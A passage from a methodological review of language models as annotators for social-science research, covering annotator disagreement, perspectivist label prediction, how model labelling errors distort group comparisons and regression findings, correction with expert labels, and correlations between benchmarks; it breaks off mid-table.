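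To estimate how often people slip, Gordon and colleagues use cases in which someone labelled the same text twice. With two categories, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a slip. If r is the share of repeated questions that get two different answers, the probability of a slip is:

slip probability = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

For example, if 18% of repeated questions get different answers, the slip probability is 10%. The corrected share of people who hold an opinion is then:

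corrected share = (observed share − slip probability) ÷ (1 − 2 × slip probability)

For the ironic reply, this correction raises the share of people who call it ironic from 60% to 62.5%. If nine people out of ten had called it ironic, the corrected share would be 100%, and the one dissenting label would count as a slip. The correction therefore removes isolated dissent but hardly changes an even split. Few datasets contain enough repeated questions to do this for each text, so Gordon and colleagues pool texts with similar levels of disagreement. Where there are no repeats, they estimate slips with a method from recommender systems, which predicts each person's label from the labels of people with similar labeling patterns.

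They then correct a classifier's score by comparing its decisions with every annotator's primary label. Their main example is toxicity in online comments, scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (0.5 by chance). Published classifiers reached 0.95 against gold labels. An imaginary classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score 1.0 against gold labels, but only 0.73 after the correction. The 0.95 therefore shows that the classifiers could predict the majority's answer, but not that most of the disagreement had gone away. On classic tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, the correction made little difference.

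The method removes only inconsistency. Someone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time has a stable primary label, so the method treats the mistake as an opinion. In Oesterling and colleagues' study, some annotators judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, and the method could leave their labels unchanged.

Slips also limit how well anyone can predict individual labels. Gordon and colleagues estimate the slip probability for toxicity at about 12%, so a system that knew everyone's primary label would still get about one label in eight wrong.

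### Does training on checkable answers make models worse at this?

Many recent language models have learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained this way are worse at predicting disagreement, where there is no single correct answer.

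The study compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it with conventional models built on the same foundations. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters. The study tested the conventional models with and without step-by-step reasoning, gave all the models either no examples or five, and used two ways of obtaining a predicted share, for a total of 60 setups. The five datasets covered hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in Reddit comments. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and told the models to consider why people might disagree.

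For each dataset, Ni and colleagues selected 200 divisive texts, on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. On these, the R1 models came closer to the human distribution than their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. On 1,000 random texts per dataset, the results were mixed:

| Measure on random texts | Comparisons the R1 models won |
|---|---|
| Distance from the human distribution | 62% |
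| Correlation with the variance of human labels | 40% |
| F1 against the majority label | 36% |

Ni and colleagues write that the R1 models had no significant advantage on random texts, although the 62% is statistically significant by their own test. People mostly agree about random texts, so a tendency to predict near-unanimity could explain why these models did better on them and worse on divisive ones. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which R1 and its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people's backgrounds might differ.

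Reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. On divisive texts, the R1 models had a worse average distance than conventional models told to reason step by step. This was true on all five datasets, with or without examples in the prompt. In five of these ten cases, the R1 models did better than conventional models that did not reason. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

None of the models did well on the divisive texts. Ni and colleagues chose these texts so that always answering "50%" would miss the true share by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over the five sizes, the language models missed it by 19 to 29 points on every dataset. Always answering "50%" would be useless on ordinary texts, but the comparison shows how far the models underestimated division or misjudged its direction.

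How researchers obtain the prediction matters even more than the type of model. They can ask the model what share of people would choose a label, or ask it for the most likely label ten times and count the answers. Asking for the share gave a smaller distance between the predicted and actual shares in 98% of comparisons on divisive texts. Counting answers was better at finding the majority label in 72% of comparisons on random texts. Larger models also improved more consistently at predicting the majority than at predicting the split on divisive texts. These results support the claim that tests with one right answer miss something, because the method that scores best on such a test can be worse at predicting disagreement.

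Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than any of the language models. On hate speech, the predictions of one such model, DeBERTa, had a correlation of 0.55 with the variance of human labels, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. On the helpfulness of chatbot answers, however, DeBERTa's correlation was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

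### Tests on models from 2026

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so newer models may behave differently. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment using 27 emotion categories plus "neutral". The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each model and used the share of answers in each category as that model's prediction.

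They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

divergence = ½ × D(people, average) + ½ × D(model, average)

Here D(p, m) is the sum over labels of p × log₂(p ÷ m). The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the reply that three of five people found ironic, predicting that 90% would find it ironic gives a divergence of 0.09, and predicting 100% gives 0.24.

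The four language models had average divergences between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same collection of comments. The spread of the language models' answers correlated weakly with the spread of people's labels, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, while RoBERTa reached 0.47. RoBERTa's lead is exaggerated if its training examples included some of the 2,000 comments.

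Much of the gap arises because the language models choose different emotions from people even when people agree with each other. On comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the language models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four language models gave too many negative labels, especially disapproval. All four tracked people's labels best for emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst for approval and realisation, which depend more on context.

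Inoshita and colleagues corrected some of this using human labels. The best of three statistical adjustments reduced the average divergence by about 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it for Qwen3-8B. Every model still did much worse than RoBERTa. However, Inoshita and colleagues estimated the shares by counting repeated answers, which did worse in Ni and colleagues' comparisons, so the models might have done better if asked for the shares directly.

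Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category and compared it with the share of human votes that category received. They used 3,575 news sentences that five people had each labelled as factual, opinion or mixed, and 2,235 online comments that at least two people had labelled for hate speech. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human votes, first for the model's probabilities and then for its most likely label alone.

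| Model | News sentences | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 / 0.294 | 0.268 / 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 / 0.259 | 0.178 / 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 / 0.303 | 0.280 / 0.332 |

The probabilities were closer to the votes than a single label was in all six cases. That comparison is easy to win, because a single label gives no weight to anyone who disagrees with it. But among the news sentences that a model labelled factual, more annotators generally agreed with the label when the model gave it a higher probability. The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled mixed. The probabilities therefore contain some information about how people will vote, even if they are poor estimates of the vote shares. Wang and Li turned off the models' additional reasoning, so their results don't show whether the reasoning models of 2026 share R1's weakness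 on divisive texts.

A researcher could also try to reproduce human disagreement by polling many models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared such a poll with a small sample of people. They used 3,000 items, each with 100 human labels, from three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 32 models gave one label per item, and the share of models choosing a label served as the prediction of the share of people who would choose it.

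A sample of people also gives an imperfect estimate of the full distribution, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to its size. This gives the poll a human equivalent:

human equivalent = expected squared error of one random human label ÷ squared error of the models' poll

For an item that splits people 60 to 40, the expected squared error of one human label is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. A poll with an error of 0.16, a third of that, would be worth three people. Averaged over the items in each of three tasks, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. A different group of 32 models, judging the toxicity of a separate set of 1,000 comments, was worth only 1.5 people.

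Li and colleagues estimate that polling an unlimited number of similar models on the inference tasks would raise the human-label equivalents only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models share many of their errors. On all four tasks, five human labels per text would show how people split more accurately than the poll of models does. Asking each model to estimate the share of people who would choose each label, instead of giving one label, might improve the poll, but the study did not test this.

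### Labels that nobody chose

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, study a more basic failure, which they call a "ghost prediction", where a model gives a text a label that none of its human annotators chose. They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ratings of hate speech, offensiveness, violence and acceptability. The larger models usually made fewer ghost predictions, but they were more confident in those they made. A researcher who checks only the labels a model is unsure about could therefore miss them.

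The number of ghost predictions also depends on how many people labelled each text. The offensiveness dataset, which had an average of 32 annotators per text, had the lowest rates of ghost predictions. People used 92% of the available ratings on a typical text, so there were few ratings a model could predict that nobody had chosen. In the violence dataset, about six people labelled each text and used only 35% of the available ratings. Some ghost predictions there may be opinions that a larger group would have included.

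Lai and colleagues also compared the models' ghost predictions with the rating patterns of ten demographic groups. A model's profile built from any of the other three datasets was least similar to that of young men from sub-Saharan Africa in the offensiveness dataset. They suggest that the models share a bias from their training data. But the results were almost identical for all four models and all three datasets, and this uniformity could also come from the method, which summarised each annotator's pattern with three numbers.

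### Predicting what each person will say

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test of perspectivism, a competition in which fifteen teams built systems to predict soft labels, individual labels or both on four datasets. One dataset contains 18,778 Twitter and Reddit exchanges in nine languages, labelled for irony by 506 people, with about five labels per exchange. The others cover sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another.

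The table shows the error on individual labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of labels that a system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which use rating scales, it is the average distance between the system's prediction and a person's rating, as a share of the whole scale.

| Task | Annotators in total | Always guessing the commonest label | Best system | Reduction in error |
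|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 35% |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 | 64% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 78% |

Only the winning system did significantly better on irony than always guessing the most common label. Results were better for predicting the share of people who chose each label, where the best Manhattan distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because about five labels per exchange give only a rough estimate of how people in general would label it.

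The large gains on inference and paraphrase came under unusually good conditions. The same four people labelled all the texts and explained their labels, and all three leading systems used the explanations. An explanation often reveals the label it supports, so the gains would mean less if a system had access to explanations for the test texts. Each of these test sets also had only 50 items.

Systems could use the labels a person had given before and demographic details such as age, gender and nationality. Past labels helped large language models far more than demographics did. Showing the winning team's model examples of an annotator's earlier labels brought large gains on every dataset, while demographic details made almost no difference. Demographics were more useful to some of the smaller fine-tuned models. One team's RoBERTa system, for example, improved when given annotators' nationality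 and ethnicity.

A language model may not imitate a person even when given detailed background information about them. In a study of labels for what tutors do in online lessons, He et al. gave models profiles of individual experts, including their writing and doctoral dissertations. The predictions hardly varied from one expert to another but varied much more between models from different companies.

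In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the system that came second. They gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's past labels and asked it to predict the next one. On irony, its error was 0.300. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had errors of 0.375 to 0.399 with the same method, worse than always guessing the most common label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this partly to poor support for some of the nine languages. All three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a leading model of late 2026 would do.

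GPT-4o and the other models often predicted that everyone would agree about texts that looked straightforward but had divided annotators. For example, a post recalled old Indian coins and when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and someone replied, "How old are you?" Taken literally, the reply is an ordinary question, but more than half of the annotators called it ironic.

The models were better at picking up annotators' habits. In the paraphrase dataset, where ratings run from −5 to 5, one annotator rated most pairs of unrelated questions 0, while the others usually gave them negative ratings. The models learned to predict 0 for that person and never predicted it for two annotators who rarely used it. Learning how someone uses the rating scale reduces the error, but it isn't the same as knowing how they will interpret a new text.

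Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether a system could predict the labels of people who weren't in the training data, such as members of a community the original annotators did not represent.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) studied which people such systems fail to predict. They ran 15 specialised prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets. Some of the algorithms were similar to those that recommend films, and none were prompted language models. The researchers compared the error for each annotator with how many texts that person had labelled and how often they disagreed with others.

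The algorithms made larger errors on people who disagreed more often with other annotators. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's disagreement was associated with an extra squared error of 0.025, as a share of the squared rating range. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is 250 squared points, which would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. Error did not vary significantly with the number of texts a person had labelled. The study is correlational, so it does not show what would happen if the same person labelled more texts.

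An algorithm that relies on what most people say will do worst on people who disagree with the majority. A low average error can therefore hide poor predictions for the people whose views perspectivism is meant to include, so researchers should report the error for frequent dissenters separately.

### Predicting a dispute is not settling it

If a model correctly predicts that 60% of readers will find a post hateful, the platform still has to decide whether to remove it. Gordon and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which must decide whether each video can earn advertising money. A system could predict the distribution of opinion perfectly and still lead to decisions that many users reject.

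Their corrected scores estimate how many people would agree with each decision, which is useful to know before launching a classifier. But a decision most people agree with can still be wrong, since a majority can outvote people who know more about the subject.

A model needs a reason to prefer one label when annotators disagree, and that reason depends on why they disagree. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and criticises attempts to deal with it simply by minimising it. Rereading the text may correct an oversight, and a codebook's author can clarify a rule, but when annotators have different standards of what is offensive, someone still has to choose which standard to apply.

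The tutoring study by He and colleagues gives some evidence about unclear rules, because GPT-5.6 Sol improved the codebook only when it had the experts' explanations. But the test treated the experts' decisions as correct, so it measured whether the model could reproduce their judgement, not whether it could improve on it.

The inference dataset from LeWiDi-2025 could support a more direct test. After its four annotators had labelled the items and explained their labels, they judged whether each explained label was valid, to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. This produced 7,732 judgements, but the competition used only the original labels. Researchers could ask a model which labels the annotators would reject on reflection, and compare its answers with the judgements. This would test whether the model can recognise mistakes in a dispute, but it would not show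 how to choose between two labels that the annotators still considered valid.

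## Can small labelling errors overturn a study's findings?

A model can match nearly all the gold labels and still give the wrong answer in a study that compares groups, such as one testing whether opposition politicians give more populist speeches than government politicians. The comparison depends on which texts the model mislabels as well as how many.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 opposition speeches and 200 of 1,000 government speeches are populist. This invented table shows what a researcher would find with the true labels and with three imperfect annotators.

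| Annotator | Accuracy | Opposition speeches labelled populist | Government speeches labelled populist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Mislabels 10% of every kind of speech | 90% | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Misses 100 populist opposition speeches | 95% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Wrongly calls 100 opposition speeches populist | 95% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

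The 90% accurate annotator only blurs the result. If an annotator mislabels the same share e of populist and other speeches in both groups, then:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

When e is 10%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 but keeps its direction. The two 95% accurate annotators make half as many errors, but all of their errors are in opposition speeches, so one annotator hides the gap and the other doubles it. If both sides had been equally populist, 100 false alarms among opposition speeches would have created a 10-point gap. A model could easily make such errors by mistaking harsh criticism of the government for populism, since most of that criticism comes from the opposition.

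Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated labelling errors in 10,000 patient records, where a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. An annotator that mislabelled 15% of the records at random gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was 93.6% accurate gave 0.37, because it mostly missed side effects in patients who had taken the drug. Another that was 93.8% accurate gave 1.43, because it mostly missed them in the comparison group.

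Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, the human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to credit the country's officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this finding, but not because of small errors. One of those two models labelled 50% of the news fragments differently from a model that confirmed the finding, so their labels probably reflected different definitions of attributing news to an official.

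### Eighteen models and 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, covering topics such as stance, ideology, hate speech and humour. They put together 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with the labels, each about a difference between two groups of texts. For example, a researcher might ask whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Eighteen models, from open ones with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

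For each hypothesis, the team ran the same regression with the human labels and with a model's labels, and checked whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The team distinguished four errors:

- A Type I error, or false positive, is a significant difference that the human labels do not show.
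- A Type II error is a failure to detect a difference that the human labels do show.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in the wrong direction (S stands for sign).
- A Type M error is a difference in the right direction but of the wrong size (M stands for magnitude).

The overall risk combines the first three:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) ÷ 2

The Type I rate covers only hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates cover only those with one. Dividing the sum of the three rates by two therefore averages the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis. The table shows five of the models, along with labels assigned at random.

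| Annotator | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.6% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | not applicable |

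Across all 18 models, the risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% to 50%. The measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, regardless of which is more common in practice, so it does not show that 31% of published findings based on GPT-4o's labels are wrong. It also counts a conclusion as wrong if a result moves from just inside the significance threshold to just outside it, even if the estimate hardly changes. When a difference was just short of significance with the human labels, it was significant with the models' labels in close to 70% of cases. But errors were also common far from the threshold.

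A study that uses random labels will miss nearly every real difference between groups but rarely find a false one, because the labelling errors are unrelated to group. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences more than three times as often. Its errors must therefore often depend on which group a text belongs to, as they would if it mislabelled the opposition's criticism as populism.

A dishonest researcher could also try many models and prompts and report only the one that gives the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. The 94.4% figure partly reflects the number of attempts, at least 90 for each hypothesis. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 90 attempts would produce at least one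 in 99% of cases.

### What lowered the risk?

Larger models had lower risk, but with diminishing returns. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one cut the risk by about 14 percentage points, and moving from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another 5. Higher F1 scores usually went with lower risk too, but one task had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%.

Baumann and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare possible causes of wrong conclusions. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation the model explained. But the model explained only 15% of the total variation, so most of what makes a conclusion go wrong remains unknown.

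The risk was no higher on tasks where human annotators agreed less. This is weak evidence about contested concepts, because the team had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which left agreement perfect for most of the tasks where its level was known.

Human labels were the most effective remedy. When the team used 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that included a model. However, 1,000 texts made up as much as 70% of a dataset in this test. With only 1,000 labels from a collection of a million speeches, researchers would miss many differences that they would find using the full collection.

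### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models in this study were no newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, and nobody appears to have rerun the whole study on 2026 models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) ran the closest test in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They gave 20 models, released between August 2025 and May 2026, two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the models read 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days and decided on which day each person had consumed fewer calories, where the true split was nearly even.

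The researchers tried 11 settings, varying the prompt, the randomness of the output and the number of texts the model read at once. They counted a false effect when a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries.

The newest models did well on the reviews. None of the five released from mid-April 2026 onwards attributed as many as 3% of them to AI in any setting. Batch size mattered a great deal for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, which attributed no reviews to AI when it read them one at a time but 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten.

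Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompts and analysis plan in advance, then run the study on the next suitable model released, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. In their data, 17 of 23 false effects on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries disappeared with the next model.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guessed would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. Among settings that had crossed the threshold with one model, 27% crossed it again with the next, close to the rate of about 24% for all usable combinations of model and setting, so many of the original false effects were probably luck. Waiting to retest with the next model protects against settings that crossed the threshold by luck, but not against errors that successive models share.

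### Do people also react to the wording of instructions?

Reversing the order of a codebook's entries changed more than a fifth of a model's labels in work by He and colleagues and by Li and Fang. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) borrowed similar checks from survey research. Three Llama 3.1 models sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a hypothesis, a technique or a finding. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed when Li reordered the options or asked the models what the main contribution was not. The largest model was the most stable. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unstable, so some of those matches may have been luck.

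Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can greatly affect a model's accuracy. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 80.8% with a prompt to "examine the meaning of the question" and identify the expected type of answer, but 54.6% with a prompt to identify what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Taking a majority vote over ten prompts made the results much more stable and raised average accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and leading models may be less sensitive to wording.

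Survey researchers have long known that people react to the wording of questions too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) therefore gave people and five open models the same altered instructions. The people rated how offensive texts were or identified the emotion in them. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten versions of the instructions.

Both people and models changed their answers when the researchers replaced the labels or changed their format. This is partly reasonable, since new labels can change the question, as swapping definitions does. But typing errors and a reversed list of options don't change the task, and they affected models more than people, which is a weakness in the models. The size of the difference is less certain, because the team chose some of the ten versions for their large effect on the models.

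If changed labels are spread evenly across a study's groups, they mostly make the result less clear. A researcher can check whether the finding holds by rerunning the whole analysis with several prompts, because comparing accuracy scores would not reveal errors concentrated in one group.

### Correcting estimates with expert labels

Researchers can use a model to label every text, then correct the estimate with a small sample of expert labels. Suppose a model labels 3,000 of 10,000 speeches as populist, or 30%. An expert reads a random 500 of the speeches and finds that the model wrongly labelled 35 as populist and missed 10 that were. The model therefore labelled 25 too many speeches as populist, or 5% of the sample, so the corrected share is 25%.

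A regression needs a value for every speech. For those the expert did not read, the value is the model's label, with 1 for populist and 0 for anything else. For the others, it is:

corrected value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) ÷ chance of selection

Each speech had a 5% chance of selection, so a false alarm gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = −19. That value makes no sense for a single speech, but it accounts for similar errors in the speeches the expert did not read. If the model makes more errors in opposition speeches, the correction is larger there. The correction therefore works on average even when the errors depend on the group, as long as the expert's sample is random or has known chances of selection.

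In the study by Baumann and colleagues, one method of correcting for labelling errors brought false positives down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But correction also made estimates less precise, raising the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction.

Wang and Li found a better balance with newer models. They compared regression estimates with those from a full set of human labels. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for online comments (300 human labels) and protest reports (450). The corrected figures come from a method that uses the human-labelled sample to learn how to predict human labels from the model's output and other variables in the study.

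| Texts | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Online comments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 | 4.66 | 5.23 |
| Online comments | Qwen3-32B | 3.84 | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protest reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 | 4.12 | 5.19 |
| Protest reports | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 | 4.09 | 5.19 |
| Protest reports | Qwen3-32B | 4.06 | 4.30 | 5.19 |

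Correcting the models' estimates with a small human-labelled sample gave more accurate results than using that sample alone in all six cases, but in five the uncorrected estimates were even more accurate. In those five, the models' errors had little effect on the estimates, and the small human sample added noise. On a third dataset, of news sentences, correction reduced Qwen3-32B's error from 16.80 points to 11.30. A researcher without human labels can't tell whether correction would help or hurt.

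These figures use the probabilities that the models gave for each category. If a model gives each text in a group a 60% chance of being hateful, and 60% of them are, labelling them all hateful gives an average squared error of 0.40. Using 0.6 as the value for each text gives 0.24, which leaves less error to correct with the human-labelled sample. In Wang and Li's tests, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error of a simple correction by 3% to 21%, and the error of the method in the table by 1% to 4%.

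Collecting more labels from models cannot replace the expert sample. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show mathematically in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that repeated answers from one or several models do not determine the true share of positive texts without outside information about the models' errors. If all the models could be making the same mistakes, their agreement is compatible with any true share from 0% to 100%.

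### When there may be no true label

All these corrections assume that an expert can give the true label for each text in the sample, which may be impossible for contested concepts. When a text allows two readings, the expert's label reflects only one, and the correction moves the estimate towards that reading. Wang and Li used the most common human label as the reference for two of their datasets, so a different group of annotators could have produced different reference labels.

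Nakamura and colleagues, who compared models with people on 14 political science tasks, propose ambiguity-aware bounds for such cases. The researcher marks the texts for which more than one label is defensible and calculates the lowest and highest results that those labels allow:

lowest share = clear positives ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

Suppose a model labels 300 of 1,000 texts as positive, and 120 of the 1,000 are ambiguous, including 50 of those labelled positive. That leaves 250 clear positives. The positive share is 25% if none of the ambiguous texts counts as positive, and (250 + 120) ÷ 1,000 = 37% if all of them do. The true share lies in this range, provided that the labels on the clear texts are correct. The range is 12 percentage points wide because 12% of the texts are ambiguous, so a clearer codebook might narrow it, but labelling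 more texts will not.

In a large collection, people judge ambiguity in a random sample, and disagreement between models is a rough guide to ambiguity in the rest. Researchers then use the sample to correct that guide, just as they would correct labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow.

The range matters most when a study compares groups. If the share in a second group lies between 20% and 30%, the gap between the groups could be anywhere from −5 to 17 percentage points, so we can't tell which group has the larger share. Nakamura and colleagues found this problem in real data when they reanalysed which countries present climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 passages from speeches and judged 24 ambiguous. The ordinary regression and a standard correction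 both gave fairly precise estimates, but other defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

But the bounds describe the worst case. A gap of −5 points would require every ambiguous text in the first group to be negative and every one in the second to be positive. No consistent rule would label them that way if the texts in both groups were ambiguous for the same reason. For example, the dispute might be whether a threat to a country's existence counts as a security threat. A researcher can then run the analysis twice, with all such passages labelled "yes" the first time and "no" the second. If a finding holds both times, it does not depend on that dispute, even if the bounds include zero.

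## Do scores on these tasks show how well a model generalises?

A researcher can use a few hundred expert labels to check whether a model is accurate enough for one study. Chatelain and colleagues go further, treating social-science scores as a sign of how well a model will perform on work that nobody has tested it on. "Generalisation" can mean at least three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

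A model that has labelled protests correctly in one newspaper may generalise to texts from another newspaper, decade or country when the codebook stays the same. Gold labels for a sample of the new texts are enough to check whether it does.

A model may also generalise to new definitions or categories. Researchers can test this by swapping definitions, if they have gold labels for each one. A fine-tuned classifier that does well on new texts can still fail this test.

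Finally, a model may generalise to other kinds of work, such as summarising a parliamentary debate or comforting someone who is grieving. Testing this requires scores for many models on the social-science tasks, conventional benchmarks and these other kinds of work.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Models that do well on one conventional benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in *benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

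Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, complain that benchmarks contradict one another. Zhang (2026) puts their average agreement at only 0.52, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. But that figure is a Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. For normally distributed scores, this tau corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71 on Epoch's measure, so the two results are much closer than they look.

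Several studies have tried to reduce the whole table of scores to a few underlying numbers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine them:

score ≈ model's first number × benchmark's first weight + model's second number × benchmark's second weight

Scores on five benchmarks, including difficult science questions and competitive programming, were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores to within about four points. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the number of factors depends on the models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found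 three related factors, and another analysis that found one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch sees slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, weaker pattern, in which several Claude models did better at operating computers than their general level would suggest, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

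Epoch also warns that comparing old models with new ones inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. The correlations may be much weaker among the current models a developer is choosing between.

### Do social tasks rank models in the same order?

Ibrahim and Zaki's published scores for 19 language models allow a partial check of whether social-science tasks also tend to rank models alike. The table compares the model rankings on six of their tasks with the ranking on semantic change, the task about word senses.

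| Task | Rank correlation with semantic change |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.88 |
| Ideology of a news article | 0.82 |
| Persuasion | 0.69 |
| Stance towards Donald Trump | 0.45 |
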